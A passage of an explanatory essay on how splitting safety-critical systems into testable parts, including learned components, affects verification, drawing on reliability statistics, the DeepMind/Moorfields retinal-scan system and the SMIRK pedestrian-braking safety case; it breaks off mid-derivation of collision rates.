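# Splitting safety-critical systems into testable parts, and what this does for verification

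## Why testing the whole system is not enough

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Examples include flight-control computers, radiotherapy machines and the automatic brakes of a car. Engineers seldom build such a system as a single piece. They divide it into parts, state what each part has to do, and fix what information passes between parts. This division, or decomposition, lets different teams work at the same time. It also changes what engineers can show about safety, because they can test a part with a stated function by itself and, for some parts, prove mathematically that it performs that function. Showing that a system is safe has become harder since neural networks took over some of the parts, because a neural network learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

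In a car that must brake for a pedestrian, a camera delivers images, and a neural network turns each image into a list of objects and their positions. A tracker links these lists over time to work out how fast each object is moving, a planner uses this to decide whether to brake, and a controller turns the decision into brake pressure. The network is a *learned component*; the rest can be ordinary code. The list of objects is an *interface*, meaning the information that one part passes to another, together with what each side assumes about it. For example, the planner might assume that any pedestrian within 50 metres appears in the list within 0.3 seconds. If the perception team guarantees this provided the lens is clean and the headlights work, the two sides have a *contract*, meaning a guarantee about outputs that holds as long as certain assumptions about inputs are true.

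*Verification* means showing that a system or part meets its stated requirements. *Validation* means showing that the system, and the requirements themselves, are adequate for the real task. The network could pass every test on pedestrians within 50 metres and the car could still hit someone, because 50 metres is too short at motorway speed or because the requirements didn't count a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian. Verification would not find either mistake, because both are in the requirements. Verification and validation also depend on the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is designed to work. If the car never leaves city streets, 50 metres may be enough.

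Engineers bring all this together in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, build such cases from claims, arguments and evidence. They want a case to cover the vehicle's operating environment, how much trust the vehicle needs, and whether it will stay trustworthy once that environment changes. For the braking car, the most direct evidence would seem to be a long test drive of the finished vehicle in which nobody is hurt.

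### How far a clean record goes

Suppose that on each approach to a pedestrian the car fails to brake with some unknown probability *p*, and that the approaches are independent of one another and typical of later use. The chance of *n* approaches without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the largest value at which such a run would still have had a 5% chance of happening:

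(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand approaches without a failure support at most the claim that the car fails less than about three times in a thousand. Similarly, if failures arrive at a constant rate, *t* hours without one put the 95% upper bound on that rate at 3/*t* per hour.

Assuming that tests are independent is generous, since a thousand approaches on one street on one sunny afternoon are not a thousand separate trials. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative bounds that account for an assessor's doubts about independence. Accounting for those doubts is unlikely to shorten the testing.

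The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. By the 3/*t* rule, showing this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy of the system. The target is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the official figure excluded software faults, which they think is unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

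Testing more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. With ten copies running, the expected wait for a single failure is about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

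Cars have a weaker safety target and much larger fleets. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles by then. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles without one. Whole-vehicle testing can therefore provide some evidence about the more common harms.

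At the assumed speed, 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls this figure silly and questions the limit of 100 cars. He estimates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that a larger fleet would shorten the time, but most cars in a fleet of that size would already be in customers' hands, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before release. Jones was replying to Strigini, who had named a deeper difficulty: the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Over 14 years, a manufacturer will replace the software many times.

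### What a software change does to old evidence

Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures found so far and use it to estimate how reliable a program is after the latest repair. In effect, they carry the old test record forward and add a little for the improvement expected from fixing a fault.

Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed bugs from one program, its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first removal to below 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and the last would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving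 those that rarely cause one. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also do harm, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to how much. To trust the repaired program as much as the old one, people must be confident that the repair added no new fault. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain that confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without failures.

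*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a worst-case bound on how much the old version's record supports confidence in a new one. Suppose the old version is known to fail on a fraction *p* of demands, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure probability could then be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. With one failure per 10,000 demands and 99% confidence, this is about one in 100. The remaining 1% of doubt outweighs the old record because a new version that is worse could fail on every demand. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and failure-free tests of the new version lower it, but it is still far higher than most people would expect after a small fix.

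Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's self-driving cars. The software kept changing during that time. Such models follow the general trend, but an individual software change may not improve reliability. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own.

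### Where confidence could come from instead

Littlewood and Strigini frame the problem in Bayesian terms, as how far evidence should change an assessor's belief. If an assessor starts with no opinion and sees the system run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, there is an even chance of a thousand more. An assessor who needs a median life of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing starts.

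So nearly all the confidence must come from evidence other than the test record. One possible source is a good development process, but if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the expected chance that it succeeds again is only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. Zhao and colleagues studied how justified confidence gained before road testing can reduce the miles needed afterwards, and the calculations in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggest that it can reduce them to a feasible number, but only if that confidence is already high. The other possible source is the structure of the system. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft computers, states the principle of designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

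### Three ways to cut

The simplest way to split a system is into parts that run in sequence, like the chain from a car's camera to its brakes. If the car can fail only when some part breaks its contract, its failure rate is at most the sum of the parts' rates, whether or not the parts fail independently. Splitting alone makes testing harder, because if four parts together may fail once in a billion hours, each may fail, on average, only once in four billion. It helps because of the kinds of test that a part allows. Testers can run the perception network on recorded images far faster than real time, stage a rare situation a thousand times, and perhaps prove something about the brake controller. Kalra and Paddock give the example of the curtain airbag, whose makers can test the component's inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures because they can define the operating conditions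 and recreate them in a laboratory. Evidence about the perception network also remains valid if engineers rewrite the tracker, provided the interface and its assumptions stay the same.

All of this depends on the claim that the car can fail only when a part breaks its contract. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such models are usually derived directly from the design, so they leave out whatever the designer left out. Recorded images also omit the *closed loop*, in which the car's braking changes the camera's next images. Two parts can each meet their contracts even though the contracts don't fit together, and real collisions have started this way.

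Redundancy puts parts *in parallel*. If the car has a second channel, perhaps based on radar, and either channel can apply the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only when both channels do. If each misses one in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss together once in 100 million. By the 3/*n* rule, testers could support the figure for each channel with 30,000 trials without a miss, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million. However, a false alarm in either channel also stops the car. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, uses this kind of multiplication to argue mathematically that less test data is needed.

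Multiplying two channels' miss rates gives their joint miss rate only if the channels fail independently. Suppose one approach in 100 is hard, such as a figure in dark clothes in heavy rain, and each channel misses one in ten of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each channel then misses one in 1,000 overall, and multiplication predicts a joint miss once in a million. The true figure is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, even though neither channel influences the other. This is *dependent failure*, in which two parts fail together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say it happens because some inputs are hard for both parts. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

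Testing directly for independence runs into the same problem as testing the whole system, because joint failures may be too rare to observe. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would put joint failures at around one in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million, a hundred years of testing would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers would accept a rate about a thousand times too low. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* that diverse channels make a system more dependable without making its dependability any easier to assess.

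A third arrangement uses a simple part to monitor a complex one. However complex the planner is, a separate *checker* compares the distance to the nearest object with the stopping distance and brakes when the margin runs out. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety functions in separate, simple subsystems that are as independent as possible of the main controls, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend safety monitors as a way to reduce the trust needed in learned parts. The tester then has less to examine and a reliability target that testing can reach. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidance for nuclear plants allows no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety software, and 30,000 failure-free trials can support a claim at that level. If the planner needs such a checker to step in once every 1,000 hours, dangerous failures would occur once every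 ten million hours on average.

That calculation holds only if the checker is just as reliable on the demands that the planner's mistakes produce. If the checker reads the same list of objects as the planner, it will miss any pedestrian left off that list. The checker also needs a safe action to fall back on. Braking is usually safe on a city street, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple option.

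### What learning changes

These arguments were developed for code that people wrote, and a learned component undermines several of them. Verification needs a requirement to check against, but Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that one reason for using machine learning is that nobody can program the function. No one can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image show a pedestrian. Testers can still set a limit on the error rate, which Bensalem and colleagues regard as fairly straightforward for object detection. But an error rate is only meaningful for a given mix of situations, and the test set has a different mix from the road.

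A tester learns less from inspecting the inside of a network than from inspecting a program. In code, a variable has a meaning and a statement has a purpose, so a tester can check that the tests have exercised every statement. The units of a network have no assigned function, so test coverage measures borrowed from software may, as Bensalem and colleagues warn, have little to do with the property being tested. Proof methods exist, but they work only for small networks or for changes to a few inputs at a time. They most often show that small changes to one given image leave the answer unchanged, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this does not support a claim about the robustness of the whole system. They suspect that some vision networks cannot in principle be verified against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

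Machine learning also weakens the prior belief on which the Bayesian argument depends, that the system may have no faults. An assessor can believe this of a small, carefully written program, but Bensalem and colleagues observe that failures in neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to believe it of them.

Retraining a neural network makes the problem of bad repairs worse. A programmer who repairs one function can often trace which others depend on it. But a network computes all its answers from one shared set of numerical weights, and further training can change any of them. Teaching the network to recognise wheelchairs may alter its response to cyclists at dusk, and engineers can only find out by testing it again. This matters in a field where, as Bensalem and colleagues note, engineers work by continual improvement.

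A boundary around the network can help contain the problem. After retraining, engineers can run the network against its contract again and leave the brake controller alone. An *end-to-end* system, which developers train as a whole from raw input to final output, may not allow this. People also use the term for a single network with no intermediate output that engineers can inspect. Such a network would have no list of objects, but a system trained as a whole can still have one.

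Bensalem and colleagues ask whether, and how, guarantees about components can support claims about the entire system. In the braking car example, a tester may have good figures for the network, a proof for the brake controller and a clean record for the checker, and must work out what these together show about the pedestrian's safety. Designers of eye-scan readers, aircraft systems and driving software have split their systems in different places to try to answer the same question.

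## An eye-scan system built from two networks

In 2018 a team from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Moorfields Eye Hospital split a medical decision between two neural networks. The first network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types. The second uses only that map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. Both networks are learned, so nobody can check either line by line, but an eye doctor can look at the map that passes between them.

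In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) explain why they split the system there. The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which resembles ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light. One scan covers a block of tissue 6 mm wide around the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. Scans differ partly because scanners differ, and partly because the same disease looks different from one patient to the next. A single network has to learn every combination of scanner and disease appearance, which De Fauw and colleagues say typically takes millions of labelled scans. In their design, the first network handles differences between scanners and the second handles differences between patients.

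### What each network learned from

To train the first network, ophthalmologists coloured in the tissues on 877 scans from one type of Topcon scanner. They coloured only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, so the whole job took as much work as colouring 21 complete scans. Their 15 labels included normal tissue, fluid inside the retina, fluid beneath it, and flaws in the image such as the gap left by a blink.

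The second network needed many more examples, but each took less work to produce. The team ran 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients through the first network and paired the resulting maps with diagnoses, which came from searching clinical notes and reviewing the scans. The second network uses a map to estimate probabilities for ten diagnostic labels and for four levels of referral: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. The patient's most urgent disease determines the correct level. For example, new blood vessels growing beneath the retina are urgent because they can quickly destroy sight. "Observation only" is for people with none of the listed diseases.

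This split allows the first network to be tested by itself, by comparing its maps with the ophthalmologists' colouring. The team held back 224 scans for this test but also used them to choose the network's design, so the test was not fully independent. Testing the two networks together gives stronger evidence.

### Comparison with clinicians

The main test used scans of 997 patients who were not in the training data. The team worked out each patient's correct referral from the full medical record, including what doctors learned after the scan. The system got 55 referrals wrong, an error rate of 5.5%.

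Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields judged the same patients as the system, at first using only the scan, as it did. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, which did not differ significantly from the system's. The other six clinicians did significantly worse, with error rates between 10% and 24.1%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, a review of the field. The clinicians then judged the patients again with a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. Five performed about as well as the system, which still had only the scan, and three remained significantly worse.

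The worst error the system could make is to send an urgent patient away for observation, and it did this to none of the 252 urgent patients. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a claim that the error occurs in fewer than about 1.2% of urgent cases. The claim applies to patients like those in the test, who all came from one hospital's clinics in and around London. The team also left out conditions with fewer than ten cases and scans too poor to read, so the test did not measure how well the system handles very rare diseases.

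### Changing the scanner

De Fauw and colleagues then tried a different scanner, Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis. Its images have higher contrast than Topcon's and show the tissue below the retina more clearly. The unchanged system gave the wrong referral for 46.6% of 116 new patients scanned with the Spectralis. The first network had mislabeled the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina, and the second network had worked from the faulty maps.

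Ophthalmologists then coloured in 527 slices from 152 other Spectralis scans. The engineers retrained the first network on these slices and the original 877 scans, and left the second network unchanged. On the same 116 patients, the system now made four errors, or 3.4%.

The second network could stay unchanged because its input is a block of labels, not the scan, and "fluid beneath the retina" means the same thing whichever scanner took the picture. So what the network had learned from nearly 15,000 scans about how diseases affect these tissues still applied. In contract terms, the retrained first network still provided the guarantees that the second relied on.

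That contract requires more than correct labels. The Spectralis takes 49 slices and the Topcon takes 128, so the engineers had to rescale the maps to the size the second network expects. The second network was also trained on maps from the original first network, including its mistakes. A retrained first network that made different mistakes could have caused errors in the second, even if it made fewer mistakes than the original. This part of the contract would be hard to write down, and the main evidence that it held is the test on 116 patients.

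That test was too small to show that the system works better on the new scanner than on the old one. Four errors in 116 patients are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 9%. Only 34 of the patients needed urgent referral, and even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as about 9%. Five retina specialists, who also had the patients' notes, each made between two and four errors on the same 116 patients.

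Besides using 152 extra scans, the engineers gave the first network a separate input branch for each type of scanner and used another 112 labelled Spectralis scans to choose between designs. In a smaller trial with a third scanner, made by Zeiss, the unchanged system had an error rate of 16.4% on 61 scans. Retraining the first network with six coloured scans reduced this only to 9.8%.

Splitting the system into two networks meant the team didn't have to collect thousands of new diagnoses to retrain the second one. They still had to test the whole system again, because they could check whether the referrals were right only by using patients with known outcomes.

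### What a clinician can see in the map

The team built a viewer that shows the thickness of ten tissue types across the retina, the volume of each, and the labels on any slice. A clinician can use it to check whether the fluid that prompted a referral is there. In one published example, cloudiness in the eye had weakened the signal in part of the scan. Some of the maps showed a hole in the retina that didn't exist, and the system gave no clear answer on whether the patient needed a referral. A clinician who compares the map with the scan can see that the apparent hole is a patch of weak signal.

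The system draws several maps of each scan because some parts have no single correct reading. The engineers trained five copies of the first network on the same data, but with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. The five maps agree where the image is clear but may differ where it is ambiguous, and the viewer can cycle through them so that the doubtful area visibly changes. Five copies of the second network then process each map, and the system averages the 25 sets of probabilities. The referral therefore reflects doubt about the tissue, which a single map would not have conveyed to the second network.

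Disagreement between the maps can also serve as a warning. The five maps differed greatly on the first Spectralis scans, and De Fauw and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could be used for automatic quality control. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are correct. Five copies of one design trained on the same scans are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which is another case of dependent failure.

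The system can also produce a plausible map and still recommend the wrong referral. In another published example, an 84-year-old man had geographic atrophy, a loss of retinal tissue that called for a routine referral. The system recognised the atrophy but recommended an urgent referral because new blood vessels might be present. Its map showed material beneath the retina that suggested such vessels had grown there in the past. A clinician could accept that map and still disagree with the recommendation, and the viewer doesn't explain how the second network got from the map to the recommendation. Even with all the information, the eight clinicians all agreed on only 63.5% of cases.

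De Fauw and colleagues argue that the map reduces the risk of misdiagnosis. Their study compared the system with clinicians, but it didn't compare clinicians who had the map with those who didn't, so whether the map helps clinicians catch the system's errors remains untested.

### What the cut cost

To test whether the map reduced accuracy, the team trained a single network to go straight from raw scan to referral. It had nearly the same design as the second network and learned from the same 14,884 cases. Five copies of it together also had an error rate of 5.5%. For this task, then, the map made no measurable difference to accuracy, although developers of driving systems often find that fixed interfaces hurt performance.

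The team reported this comparison only for the Topcon scanner. To show that splitting the system is what let it adapt to the Spectralis scanner with so few new scans, they would also have had to retrain the single network on a similar number of Spectralis scans and measure how far its error rate fell. The single network might well have done worse, because it would have had only a few hundred examples to learn how each disease looks on the new scanner. But it could also have reused much of what it had learned from the Topcon scans.

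*The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* (Kaothanthong, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison with 14,327 images from a Spectralis scanner. One network classified the images directly into seven groups, while two others classified them after software had marked out the layers of the retina. On average, the direct network recognised 62.6% of the cases in each group, compared with 72.9% and 71.4% for the other two.

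This is only weak evidence that marking the layers first helps. Overall accuracy rose from 93.1% to 94.8% at best. The abstract gives a *p*-value of 0.059 for that difference and the results section gives 0.049, which fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The images came from one brand of scanner, and the team didn't test the networks on data from elsewhere.

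Kaothanthong and colleagues also noticed that one of their two methods fills each layer with a flat colour and so discards the detail inside it. The DeepMind map does the same. It gives each point one of 15 labels, and a single label covers all the normal layers of the retina. If one layer becomes thinner, the map can show only that the retina as a whole is thinner. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that their map may leave out information needed for other diagnoses, such as the state of the nerve fibre layer, which matters in glaucoma. They suggest allowing several labels at each point or adding continuous measurements. The equal error rates show only that the map keeps enough information for these four referral levels, so anyone using it for another purpose has to check again that it keeps enough.

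### The system in high-street opticians' practices

The 2018 tests used old scans from a single hospital. *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the same system on new patients at British optometry practices. The tissue map doesn't depend on the scanner, but the first network has to accept the scan file before it can produce the map. The system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. It supported two of the makes of scanner in use there, and even for those, 30% of the images had an unsuitable size or format.

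Among the 204, the system recommended referral for 96.4% of the people who needed one. It also recommended referral for 80% of those who didn't, but that group was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 63% to 92%. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the system identified 74% of urgent cases. Hospital specialists who reviewed scans remotely identified 96%, but they judged a different group of patients and had those patients' clinical histories.

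The researchers think the gap probably arose because the system's fixed rules call for a referral whenever a listed disease is present, while the clinicians also considered the patient's history and wishes. Someone with an old, stable condition, for example, might not need a hospital visit. When the researchers scored the system against its own rules instead, every referral it recommended was correct, and its agreement on diagnoses rose from 68.1% to 82.6%. The system therefore did much better at verification, which checks it against its stated requirements, than at validation, which checks it against the clinic's needs. The researchers made this second comparison only after seeing the results, and the remaining disagreement over diagnoses shows that the rules weren't the only problem.

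When the study came out in 2018, Afifi-Sabet reported in *DeepMind’s AI can detect eye disease as accurately as world-leading doctors* that DeepMind hoped to bring the system to more than 30 Moorfields sites once regulators approved it. The system does not appear to have been approved. Eye News, a magazine for eye specialists, has since reported that the only part of the National Health Service using AI for eyes in routine care is Scotland's screening programme for diabetic eye disease. Regulators have approved other products. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues counted 36 in Europe, Australia and the United States, most of them for detecting diabetic eye disease, and found no published evidence of performance for seven.

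A later system also measures first and decides second, but uses a written rule in place of the second network. Hogg, Talks and colleagues used software to measure fluid in the retinas of patients already under treatment for new blood vessels. Their rule flagged the disease as active if the fluid had increased by more than a set volume. The rule was right 95.3% of the time when it indicated no activity, but only 57.8% of the time when it indicated activity. Anyone can read such a rule and see why it flagged a patient, so testers only need to check whether the measurements are accurate and the thresholds sensible.

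### Foundation models for the retina

Since 2018, researchers have built *foundation models* for the retina, which are large networks trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. These could weaken the case for a separate map by reducing the number of labelled scans that direct diagnosis needs. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared 13 versions of networks that classify OCT images directly. RETFound, a retinal foundation model with 303 million parameters, reached an accuracy of 97.29%. A general-purpose image network less than a tenth of its size reached 97.96%. Prior training mattered more than size. Networks with it averaged 96.9%, and those without it averaged 91.8%. These figures can't be compared with the DeepMind system's 5.5% error rate, because the tasks and patients differ. No one seems to have tested both approaches on the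 same patients before and after a change of scanner.

A foundation model can also produce the map. *MIRAGE* (2025) presents one that marked layers and areas of disease in OCT scans more accurately than the other foundation models tested. Engineers could in principle replace the first network with such a model and keep the second, provided that the new model produced the same labels and they tested the pair again.

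*SAIL* (2026) describes a design between the two approaches. Its developers first train a network to mark the layers of the retina, then add a classifier and train the network again for diagnosis. The classifier works from the network's internal features, which carry more detail than a finished map. The developers expect these features to keep their link to anatomy, but nothing in the second round of training explicitly enforces it. Testing the layer maps after the first round therefore wouldn't show what information the final classifier uses. Engineers also couldn't replace the first stage for a new scanner and assume that the second would still work.

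## Automatic braking: from a vehicle requirement to a requirement on the network

The eye-scan team could test its whole system on past patients whose outcomes were in hospital records. Engineers who build an automatic brake for pedestrians have no such records, and they can't put people in front of the car to find out how good its neural network needs to be. They have to work out what the network must do from what the car must do. Few such derivations are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), by a Swedish group of companies and researchers, gives one for SMIRK, an emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. It includes the requirements, the data, the test results and the argument that connects them.

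SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates how soon the car will hit one if neither changes speed or direction. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for pedestrians and draws a box around any it detects. A second network, the *anomaly detector*, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. Finally, a few written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

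The team kept the operational design domain very small so that it could finish a complete case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### From two hazards to a list of numbers

At a workshop, the team identified two potentially fatal hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing when the car suddenly brakes by itself.

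The vehicle requirement is that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which covers both hazards. The "if" became a requirement that the network identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates that a collision is less than four seconds away, and the "only if" became a requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data.

A tester still can't check either of these without knowing how many errors are too many. The team therefore set these limits:

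- The network must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It may make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

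Four robustness requirements extend this performance to every situation in the design domain and to upright pedestrians of any pose, size and appearance.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The team built its safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. Each stage produces documents and part of the safety argument, and a failure at one stage may require the engineers to return to an earlier one.

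In Stage 1, engineers use the whole system's safety requirements, design and operating environment to decide which requirements fall on the learned component. Under AMLAS, they record an explicit assumption that the system requirements are correct, and the evidence for this belongs in the safety case of the whole vehicle. An AMLAS case for SMIRK's network therefore can't establish that four seconds is early enough to start looking for a pedestrian. The team took that figure from an earlier system and checked it separately against braking distances.

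In stage 2, engineers translate the requirements on the component into ones that testers can measure on a network, like the limits above. They then validate the translation, usually by expert review or simulation. SMIRK's developers held a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the requirements individually and then compared findings. The inspection produced two of the four robustness requirements, those on size and appearance.

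Stage 3 covers the data for training and testing. AMLAS calls for requirements on the data's relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, and SMIRK has 20 of them. For example, the images must show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, from every angle, at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. The team generated all the images in the simulator, using eight human figures that each went through 616 scripted scenes. Five plain shapes, such as cones and spheres, represented objects for which the car should not brake. The proportions of men, women and children roughly follow those among pedestrians killed in Sweden, but the team raised the share of women to reduce bias.

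Engineers divide the data into a development set, a set for the developers' own tests and a verification set, which they keep hidden from the developers. The SMIRK team put different figures in each set. They trained the network on two men and one woman. The verification set showed a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child, so the network received its first images of a child during verification.

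In stage 4, developers train the network, test it and record their decisions. In stage 5, people who didn't develop the network test it on the hidden data. One company led the development of SMIRK's network and another led the verification. In stage 6, engineers put the network into the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and plan for the errors they expect in use.

### What the tests found

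The verification set contained 208,884 images. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the network's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Borg and colleagues report results for the network alone and for the network with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
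| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The position error never exceeded 12.8 cm, and the network was fast enough. The network alone missed only about 0.14% of the images that showed a pedestrian within 80 metres. The 96.1% looks worse because the team divided by all the images, including those without a pedestrian.

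By itself, the network made twice as many false detections as the limit allows. The anomaly detector solved this by rejecting every plain shape, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and the share of sequences with repeated misses rose to 2.3%. The written requirement allows 1%, but the team compared the result with a limit of 3% and recorded a pass. Neither the network alone nor the network with the detector meets all four written limits.

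The results by type of pedestrian show whom the anomaly detector rejected. These figures are for all distances, including those beyond the 80-metre limit.

| Pedestrians | Missed by network alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Men | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |

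The network missed children mostly when they were more than 80 metres away and only a few pixels high. Within 50 metres, the full system missed 0.81% of children. The result for men is more worrying. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of missed images from 54 to 2,600, all showing the construction worker, who was the only man in the verification set. Across all pedestrians, the detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to stop.

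The anomaly detector is also a learned component. It compresses the contents of the box, reconstructs them and treats a large error as a sign of something unfamiliar. It was trained on the same three figures as the pedestrian network, so a man in work clothes may have looked too different from them. In the running system, once the detector rejects an object, the object stays rejected, however clearly later images show a person, and the car leaves braking to the driver. The team chose this response because a driver can make up for a missed pedestrian more easily than for ghost braking, but the design reduces the risk of ghost braking by increasing the risk of missing a pedestrian.

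The evidence is weaker than the large number of images suggests. The images are frames from about 1,850 scripted scenes with three human figures, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. The results by sex and age each rest on a single figure, so they can't show whether the system works equally well for men and women.

For stage 6, the team ran the full system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker. It never braked in another 13 scenarios with plain shapes. The results were the same when the team repeated all the scenarios with small random changes.

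In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, a person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed when it struck them. Both scenarios passed verification because the vehicle requirement is about braking, and the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. Judging whether a car that starts braking this late is safe enough is part of validation.

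### From missed images to collisions per kilometre

None of the SMIRK limits is a limit on how often the car may hit someone. The 93% comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they didn't derive it from an acceptable collision rate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows what such a derivation could look like for a simpler car that drives at constant speed along a straight road and must stop for stationary objects.

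The number of collisions depends on how often the car meets an object and how often it fails to stop for one:

expected collisions per km = expected objects per km × probability of hitting an object

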